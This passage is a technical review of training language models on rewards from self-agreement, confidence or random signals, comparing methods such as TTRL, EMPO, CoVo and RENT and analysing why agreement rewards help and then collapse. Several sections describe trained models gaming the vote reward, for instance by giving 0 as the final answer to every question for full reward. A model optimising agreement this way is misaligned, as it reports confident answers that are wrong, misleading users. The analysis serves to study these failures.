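On general questions, worked examples in the prompt account for much of the improvement. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, but the model reached 46.8% with five worked examples and no further training. GRPO, which used the answer key, reached 54.5%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the examples scored slightly higher than EMPO, at 35.3% against 34.1%.

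### Agreement within the reasoning

EMPO and majority voting look only at final answers. CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also looks at how early a rollout starts to favour its own answer. It divides the reasoning into steps and measures, at each point s, how far the model is from each final answer y that appears in the group:

d(s, y) = −(1/|y|) Σ log π(yⱼ | s, earlier tokens of y)

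Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The distance is small when the model would be likely to write y if it had to answer immediately. CoVo computes two numbers from these distances. Consistency (Con) is the share of points at which the rollout's own answer is the nearest. Volatility (Vol) is the position of the last point at which another answer was nearer, divided by the total number of points.

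For example, a rollout with ten points might lean towards 96 at the first three and towards its eventual answer, 108, at the other seven. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.2, since CoVo counts positions from zero. A rollout that leans towards 108 only at the last point has a consistency of 0.1 and a volatility of 0.8.

Every rollout with the same final answer gets the same main reward, computed over the G rollouts that share the answer:

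r = (1/G) ‖Σ Conᵢ (cos Volᵢ, sin Volᵢ)‖

CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable text to keep the samples varied. Because the formula divides by G, a small group of samples that settles on its answer early can receive a higher reward than a large group that settles late. A correct minority can therefore receive a higher reward than an incorrect majority, which is impossible with a majority vote.

Although the formula includes both consistency and volatility, the reward depends almost entirely on consistency. Each rollout contributes a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility. Volatility affects the length of the vectors' sum only through differences between the angles, so it has no effect if every rollout in a group is equally volatile, even if they are all highly volatile. Since the angles range from 0 to 1 radian, volatility can reduce the reward by at most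 about 12%.

It separates right answers from wrong ones in Zhang and colleagues' data. On MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, it averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But its advantage over simpler rewards is small. The table gives their MATH-500 results after training on a separate set of problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO with answer key | TTRL | EMPO | CoVo |
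|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.4% |

The three agreement rewards differ by at most four problems out of 500 for any model, which is too little to rank them. Even training with the answer key adds only two to five points here, so an agreement reward that added nothing would trail it by only that much.

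### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Another family of rewards needs no comparison between rollouts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call these certainty-based. A typical one, used in a method called RENT, is the negative average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

r = −(1/T) Σ H(π(· | x, earlier tokens))

where T is the length of the rollout and H is large when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. This works without extracting an answer, so it can apply to text that has no short answer to vote on. But it measures certainty about wording. A rollout can be sure of every next word and still reach an answer that no other rollout gives. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, RENT collapsed in 11 of 30 cases, compared with three for TTRL.

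### Gains from random rewards

Many of the results so far come from Qwen2.5 models, which can improve under rewards that contain no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
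| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Majority voting did only 5.7 points better than random rewards. It seems to recover 93% of the benefit of an answer key when gains are measured from the untrained model, but it recovers 74% of a much smaller benefit when they are measured from the model trained with random rewards.

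Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move in one update. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but when a token is already very likely, the limit restricts only the decreases. If it allows changes of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but it can reach the lower one. On average, training therefore favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes out code as part of its reasoning, and the responses that do this tend to be more accurate. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of such responses from about 65% to over 90%.

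Some of the gain was also available without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning, it should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

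Later work disagrees about the cause. Gupta and Joshi describe two rivals to the clipping explanation. The first is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The second is that clipping's bias is too small to carry a useful signal, and strong models can improve under random rewards for other reasons. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is.

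Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, but newer experiments show that such rewards can improve models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an early version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when an instruction to solve the maths problem came before the random tokens, but the results were very different without the instruction. There was nothing to solve in training, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from the questions or the rewards, and it probably learned to use what it already knew.

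Agreement does seem to provide some information, though. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority vote, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 6.1% to 17.4% on that competition and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 8.0% to 15.2%. These gains amount to only two or three problems out of 30, and two of the other three models collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also rose from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500, which is hard to attribute to random rewards alone. However, Wang and colleagues ran no random-reward control, so some of that gain could come from learning to finish a response and present its answer properly.

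## Why agreement rewards can work when many votes are wrong

A majority vote can only return an answer that the model already prefers, yet TTRL can lead a model to prefer better answers, as its results on MATH-500 showed. He and colleagues found a similar effect on another benchmark, even against a vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained model, enough to make an unlucky vote rare. The vote of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of the problems, while a single attempt by the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (He and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so it is probably AMC.)

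Training on one question alone should not correct a wrong majority answer to it. When He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately with the majority-vote reward, the majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 15% or less to more than 98% within 50 steps. A wrong majority answer would have become permanent in the same way, so any correction has to come from training on other questions.

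Wilson and colleagues explain that each update combines many questions, so the effects of wrong votes largely cancel if they push the model in unrelated directions.

### One update from many prompts

GRPO adds up the gradients of all the prompts in a batch, often 128 or more, and takes a single step with the total. Because the model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, each prompt's gradient also changes the answers to the others.

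Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a prompt's output comes from its own gradient. With batches of 64 to 128 prompts, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.83% with 64 prompts. The share was larger in smaller batches, up to 30% for the Llama model with eight prompts.

These percentages understate a prompt's own influence because the measure of change grows roughly with the square of the step's length (a step a tenth as long changed the output about a hundredth as much). Taking square roots gives 3% to 9% for the larger batches, which is still a small part of the total.

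A wrong vote therefore has little effect on whether the model improves on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer. According to a linear approximation, the update from votes still raised the expected success rate on 82% of them. Nearly all of the improvement came from other prompts, and their contribution was as large as it would have been with rewards from the answer key.

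### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare the two rewards, Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into a part along the gold update, which is the one the answer key would give, and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E

The number β measures shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. E is the misdirection, and R is its length divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is then

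(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²)

A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the votes push the model away from the gold direction. For Qwen3-4B-Base before training, β was −0.055 and R was 0.428. The cosine was therefore 0.927, an angle of about 22 degrees.

Merely shrinking the reward signal acts like lowering the learning rate. It can still matter if training penalizes drift from the original model, because the penalty does not shrink too. This may be why *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that random reward errors lead training to settle at a worse point, as well as weakening the signal.

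### How errors add up

The size of the misdirection depends on how the errors from different prompts combine. A hundred pushes of equal length add up to 100 times that length if they all point the same way, but only to 10 times if they are all at right angles. In general, if B vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the length of their sum is

√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The length of the sum grows with the square root of the batch size when ρ = 0, but any positive ρ eventually makes it grow in proportion to the batch size. The table compares unrelated vectors with vectors whose average cosine is 0.02, roughly the value for the gold gradients of Qwen3-4B-Base.

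| Prompts in the batch | Length of sum, ρ = 0 | Length of sum, ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 256 | 16 | 40 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 583 |

Even if the cosine ρ for each pair of prompts is only 0.02, the shared part is larger than the rest once the batch has more than about 1/ρ = 50 prompts.

Suppose that a fraction ε of the prompts have a wrong majority. Let s_e and s_g be the typical lengths of the error and gold gradients for one prompt, and ρ_e and ρ_g their average pairwise cosines. Applying the formula to both sums gives

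R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

For example, suppose 40% of the votes are wrong, the errors are as long as the gold gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.26 with 256 prompts and 0.07 with 4,096. If the errors instead have an average cosine of 0.02 with one another, R is 0.45 with 256 prompts and never falls below 0.40, however large the batch.

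The formula compares misdirection with the full gold update rather than with the part that remains after shrinkage. If the labels are so bad that almost none of the gold update remains, even a small misdirection can determine how the model changes.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, so they could calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same samples.

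Even two gold updates computed from different prompts are far from parallel, because most of each gradient is specific to its prompt. The fair comparison is therefore between the votes' agreement with the key and the key's agreement with itself. Wilson and colleagues split the prompts into halves and measured three cosines across the halves: votes with key (X), key with key (Y) and votes with votes (Z). They then estimated the cosine that an unlimited number of prompts would give:

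c = X / √(YZ)

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00.

| Model | Key with key | Votes with key | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
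| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

(An estimated cosine can exceed 1 even though a true cosine can't.) On average, then, the votes and the key push each model in nearly the same direction. The evidence is much stronger for the smallest Qwen model than for the Llama models. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct goes down to a cosine of 0.921, which is an angle of 23 degrees.

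The errors were also consistent with this account. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the errors of different prompts was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew roughly with the square root of the batch size, while the sum of the gold gradients grew at an increasing rate.

These comparisons leave out prompts whose responses all get the same gold reward, because the gold reward then gives no update. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removes 92 of 256 prompts. Votes still produce updates on many of these prompts, for instance when every answer is wrong but some match. Including them left the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection R from 0.43 to 0.75, so the main figures overstate the accuracy of a real training step.

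It is also unclear what the shared direction consists of. Both rewards are zero for a response without a readable answer, and only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had one at the first training step. Rewards from the votes and from the answer key would therefore both train the model to finish and state an answer, even if they had little else in common. Wilson and colleagues did not compare either update with one from a reward for readable answers alone, which would show how much of the agreement this effect explains.

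### Random errors and errors with a rule

The strongest evidence for the account comes from deliberately corrupting the gold rewards. Random flips should act like random verifier errors, which only weaken the signal, so flipping 20% of the rewards should shorten the expected update to 60% of its length without changing its direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared random flips with flips that followed a rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

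| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 20% of the rewards were wrong, random flips left the direction of the update intact, while the length rule turned it by about 73 degrees. When 31% were wrong, the length rule pushed the model slightly away from the gold direction. The length rule's errors add up because they favour short responses on every prompt.

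This result shows that a checker's overall error rate is not enough to predict its effect on learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives that a better-than-chance checker slows learning but does not reverse it when its errors are random. With the length rule, a checker that was wrong on 31% of responses still reversed the update, although it was clearly better than chance.

Other rewards that favour one kind of response on every prompt also deviated from the gold direction, though by less. A learned reward model had a cosine of 0.982. Rewarding the answer of one randomly chosen response had a cosine of 0.961, an angle of about 16 degrees. On average, this reward credits each answer in proportion to its frequency, as EMPO does, so EMPO's partial credit for smaller groups may move the update further from the gold direction than a simple majority vote would.

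In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that random flips are a poor model of real labelling errors, because a wrong label affects every response to its prompt and is still wrong the next time the prompt comes up. They took the wrong-answer labels used by Shao and colleagues and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because those answers were in fact correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean labels, and no better than when rewarded for format alone.

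The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, so even a small minority of wrong labels did harm. This is consistent with the measurements on random flips, which concern the direction of one update, not the accuracy at the end of training. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were also the model's own earlier mistakes, so they resemble wrong votes more closely than random flips do.

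Reward errors can be related even when the labels are random. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the correct answers, accuracy fell to 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A response could earn a reward only by reaching a number unrelated to the question, so the rewarded responses probably had similar flaws.

### Two training runs

To see whether the similarity lasts, Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with the answer key. Both runs used the same 256 prompts at each step, with 16 responses per prompt. They lasted 26 steps, covering less than a quarter of the 29,000 training problems, so no prompt was repeated.

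The vote and gold updates became more similar as training went on. On one fixed set of prompts, the cosine between them rose from 0.898 before training to 0.972 at step 20, because the misdirection halved. Step 10 was an exception, with a cosine of 0.810 on its own batch, and Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for it.

Training on votes also corrected wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. The untrained model's vote over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. By step 20 of the run with votes, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66 and had become wrong on only three of the other 68. Between two halves of the trained model's samples, such corrections occurred by chance in four of 55 cases. The rate after training was nearly three times as high, but this ratio is rough because there were so few cases.

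Training with the answer key changed far more majority answers than training on votes. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the key. Single-attempt accuracy rose by more similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. Training on votes therefore achieved about 90% of the key's gain in single-attempt accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in majority-vote accuracy. The model mostly learned from votes to give its most common answer more reliably.

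Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wilson and colleagues trained a second model with each reward and compared all four at step 10 on the hardest problems. The models trained with the key led by 4.9 points in majority accuracy, while models trained with the same reward differed by at most 1.0 point. The variation between runs therefore seems much smaller than the gap, although they describe the two as comparable. Doubling the batch for the run with votes did not close the gap, so too few prompts per update can't be the main cause.

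One possible cause is that small errors accumulate over many steps. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between the errors at steps 3 to 11, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than a random walk (an exponent of 0.594, compared with 0.540 when they randomized the signs of the errors). The formula for adding vectors applies to steps as well as prompts, so if the cosine stayed at 0.030, the part the errors share would dominate after about 33 steps, and many training runs last for hundreds.

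The votes also need to come from the current model. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the untrained model's majority answers, which were right on 33% of the prompts, compared with 35% for the current model's. The untrained model's labels delivered only 63% of the gold update, while the current model's delivered 98%. This may be one reason repeated voting can achieve more than the single round that Huang and colleagues used in 2022.

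Wilson and colleagues used only one model, from a family that can improve under random rewards, and did not train a model on random rewards for comparison. They also did not analyse what happened after step 15, when the vote-trained model's output became much more random.

### Training on problems with wrong majorities

He and colleagues tested more extreme cases, in which nearly all the preferred answers were wrong. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, so it favoured the responses that were most likely under the model. On these six problems, the favoured response was usually wrong. Even so, in each case training corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on.

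Those two problems were unusually easy to correct. He and colleagues had earlier trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, and its answer went from wrong to right on only two and from right to wrong on one. The two it corrected became the test problems, and on both, the model's most likely response was usually correct already. Anything that made the model favour its most likely responses might have corrected them.

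In the other experiment, He and colleagues selected 32 training problems on which the untrained model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained on these problems with the majority-vote reward. At a few early steps, one or two of the votes were right, and after step 100 none were. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

Cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The single-problem runs had no other prompts to cancel the errors, and the 32-problem run had almost no correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that even wrong votes push the model in a shared direction, which may be another part of the explanation. On prompts with wrong majorities, the gradients from votes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.009, slightly more than the 0.007 for the gold gradients, so the difference between the two kinds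 of gradient is mostly specific to each prompt.

That shared direction can't contain the right answers to the 32 problems, because the votes were almost never correct. It could contain general habits, such as finishing a solution, stating an answer or following the most likely line of reasoning. These habits would help on other problems, while each wrong answer would mainly affect the problem it came from. He and colleagues did not compare these runs with random or format-only rewards, so we can't tell whether the votes themselves added anything.

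### When errors share a direction

Wilson and colleagues conclude that votes can replace an answer key when a model's errors are specific to individual prompts, but should fail when the errors share a direction across prompts. This difference matters more than how often the votes are wrong.

Common misconceptions are likely to violate this condition. Suppose that a model leaves the appetiser out of every restaurant bill. The majority answers to 50 such problems would be 50 different numbers, but rewarding them would reinforce the same omission each time, so the gradients would add up. Wilson and colleagues predicted this failure but did not test for it. Egashira and colleagues studied a similar case, systematic verifier errors, in which one rule rewards the same mistake on every prompt.

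Updates toward wrong answers can also push the model in the same direction when the same answer keeps winning the vote. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models each possible answer's score as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a constant that is the same for every question. Each time an answer wins a vote, the update raises its constant, which makes that answer slightly more likely on every other question too. An answer that starts out common can therefore win more and more votes, which is one possible cause of the long-run decline in many of these training runs.

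Repeated prompts are a less certain case. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when prompts are repeated, because each prompt pushes the model in the same direction every time. But He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems, repeating each hundreds of times, and it did not collapse even though nearly all the votes were wrong. They suggest that a model trained on so few problems memorizes those answers without changing much elsewhere. So the errors may well accumulate, but mostly on the repeated problems.

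Gains on small test sets are also hard to explain this way. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the gold gradients exceeds the prompt-specific part only once there are 37 to 66 prompts, depending on the model. Yet TTRL more than tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Unless this model's gold gradients are much more similar across prompts than those estimates imply, cancellation within a batch is probably not the main reason for that gain.

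The condition also depends on how much the correct signals have in common, which varies between models and subjects. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with known shares of wrong labels. Llama models on mathematics and Qwen models on graph puzzles did worse on new problems once at least half the labels were wrong. Qwen models tolerated more errors in mathematics, which they had seen a lot of in earlier training. This fits the estimates of 66 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 37 and 43 for the two Qwen3 models, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure gradients.

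Checking the condition directly requires an answer key, because an error is the difference between the update from votes and the gold update. Developers could label a sample of prompts and check the condition on that sample before training on the rest. Wilson and colleagues used 151 to 636 prompts per model, and with the smaller samples they could not rule out deviations of 15 to 20 degrees.

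## How training on agreement fails

The runs in which Wilson and colleagues compared votes with the answer key lasted only 26 steps. In longer runs, the samples often agree more and more while accuracy levels off and then falls, sometimes to zero.

### Why the majority answer keeps growing

He and colleagues derive the feedback from the objective that training usually maximizes, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy:

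E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the policy that maximizes this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the update multiplies the probability of every rollout in the majority by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If the majority answer has a share p of the samples before the update and p′ after it, then

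p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether that answer is right or wrong. With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so an answer that starts with 40% of the samples rises to 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if this process continues, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes some minimum amount of progress. In the limit, the policy keeps only the lines of reasoning that end in the majority answer, in their original proportions to one another.

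The remaining share eventually shrinks geometrically. Each full update then multiplies it by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β = 1. If each update covers only a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, the multiplier is 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes about 35 updates.

The derivation uses the current policy as the reference for each new update. In practice, the penalty usually compares the policy with the original model, which would stop the majority answer's probability in the example from rising above 64%. But developers use much smaller values of β. He et al. tested β = 0.005, which makes the factor e^200, so the penalty would allow almost complete agreement even on an answer that started at 1%. In their experiments, the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

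The default runs had no penalty, so the formula explains the direction of the change better than its speed. In one run on a single problem, the odds of the majority answer grew by about 18% per step on average.

The theorem applies to one prompt at a time, and its assumption that the majority never changes is least likely to hold when two answers have similar shares. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and another 35%, with its other answers scattered, the second gets more votes in about 36% of eight-sample draws. Training then makes the winning answer more likely to win again. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this feedback as a race between the leading answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the correct answer survives as a competitive minority early in training and then disappears.

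Updates from other prompts can also change a prompt's majority answer, as they did when training on votes corrected some wrong majorities. If every majority stayed fixed, accuracy would end up equal to that of the original model's vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. Accuracy can collapse to zero only if correct majorities turn into wrong ones, which the theorem rules out.

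### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration of such a collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 rollouts and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. Trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 past AIME problems, the model came close to the best accuracy it reached when trained with the answer key.

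In training on 17,398 problems from DAPO, a harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. Accuracy then fell, while the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued past two passes through the problems.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can get the maximum reward by giving the same response to every prompt. It would get the same reward by answering every prompt correctly, so the objective alone does not favour the constant answer. The constant answer is probably easier to learn, because one response works for every question.

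He et al. found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training on votes matched and sometimes beat training with the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising, and the vote rewards matched the rewards the answer key would have given less often.

They then varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the penalty and the mini-batch size, which determines how many updates the model makes before it samples new rollouts. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The model collapsed within 20 steps when it made 64 updates on each batch. It lasted much longer with one update per batch, presumably because the rewards then came from the current policy. The most stable combination of settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

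The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts per prompt. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the training data with eight or fewer. He et al. suggest that larger groups of rollouts strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

Wang and colleagues, who separated the two sources of error in votes, found the opposite. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, accuracy was steadier with 64 rollouts than with 16. Both results could be right, because a less likely answer wins by chance less often in a larger vote, which makes training steadier but also lets the most likely answer displace the others faster. The experiments used different models and very different numbers of problems, so they don't show which effect usually matters more.

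In a more extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, took one vote per prompt and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on all three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

### The same answer to every question

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model's final answer to every question was 0.

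The model's reasoning was often still sound. For one question, it correctly calculated that preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration from 100 grams of water takes 68.4 grams of sucrose. For another, it correctly derived τ₀/k as the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. In both cases it then gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward, because all the other rollouts gave 0 too.

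Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training changed the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. This failure is milder than the one Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which the reasoning turned into nearly random text. A verifier that checks only final answers would give both the same score.

It is unclear how 0 became the most common answer. Science answers often contain units or symbols, and a program that compares them may count two forms of the same answer as different. If so, it would split the votes for a correct answer among its different forms but count every 0 together. Once 0 was the majority answer to some questions, it could have spread to others in the way that Ye and colleagues describe.

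More training on votes can't undo this. When every rollout gives 0, all the advantages are zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model still pushes the policy back, and in these experiments its weight was just 0.001.

### Why small sets of problems are safer

To test the effect of dataset size, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO containing 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. The difference held in three repeated runs.

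They also trained the model directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Its accuracy on those problems rose and then levelled off, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. This may be why TTRL, which trains on small benchmarks, so often works.

He and colleagues attribute the stability of training on small datasets to memorization of the individual answers. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a twofold difference seems small compared with the difference in outcome. They also measured the divergence on each run's own training problems, so it is weak evidence of how the models changed on other questions.

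Shafayat and colleagues offer a more direct explanation. With 30 questions, the model's samples soon agree on the answer to each one. All the advantages are then zero, so training stops by itself before the model learns to give the same answer to every question. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, and giving one fixed answer to all of them would earn more reward. When they trained on AIME 2024, the samples did come to agree on nearly every question, but accuracy stayed high.

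A small dataset is not enough to prevent collapse, however. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost none of the majority answers were correct. The majority answer's share of the samples rose steadily towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. The model probably had little accuracy to lose, but with so few correct majorities, greater agreement could do little except reinforce wrong answers.

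### What the samples lose

A wrong majority does more harm in training than in a single vote, because training on it makes the model produce the correct answer less often. After a single wrong vote, the correct answer may still be among the samples, where a better selection method could find it.

Suppose 40% of the samples initially give the same wrong answer, 20% give the correct answer, and the rest are scattered among other answers. The table shows the results of the formula with β = 1 and full updates. As the wrong answer's share grows, all the other answers, including the correct one, keep their proportions relative to each other.

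| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | At least one correct in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 83% |
| 1 | 64% | 12% | 64% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 2% | 17% |

Before training, a programmer with a good set of tests would usually find a correct program among eight samples, but after three updates all eight would usually be wrong. Training with the answer key would also become harder, because 83% of groups of eight would contain only wrong rollouts, so all their advantages would be zero.

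Experiments confirm that training on agreement narrows the range of answers. Ye and colleagues counted the different answers that Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave to each problem during training. The average fell steadily towards one when the reward came from majority voting, but stayed much higher when it came from the answer key. *JURY-RL* (2026) also reports a rapid fall for majority voting on that model.

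Training with the answer key also narrows the range of answers, but less than training on agreement does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes how pass@1 can improve while pass@k for large k gets worse, and argues that most updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256.

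The two rewards differ most on problems where all the rollouts are wrong, because only votes then make a wrong answer more likely.

### When agreement stops being informative

Agreement also becomes less useful as a sign of confidence. Before training, high agreement on a question is often evidence that the answer is right, as it was for PaLM on grade-school problems. Once the samples agree on nearly every question, agreement can't separate the questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

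Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked accuracy and the majority answer's share of the samples while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. When the reward came from majority votes, that share rose much faster than when it came from the answer key, and it soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy stopped improving at about step 125. Single-attempt accuracy was only 22.1%, so most of the answers the samples agreed on must have been wrong.

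The vote reward rises both when training is working and when it is failing, so someone who watches only that number can't tell which is happening. A model that learns to solve problems reliably will give the same answer more often across samples. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the answer key was never rewarded for votes, yet it nearly matched the vote-trained model on the vote reward.

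### Conditions that make collapse more likely

Training on agreement is more likely to fail when it runs for a long time on many problems, when the model usually gets the questions wrong, or when the model has had little earlier training in the subject.

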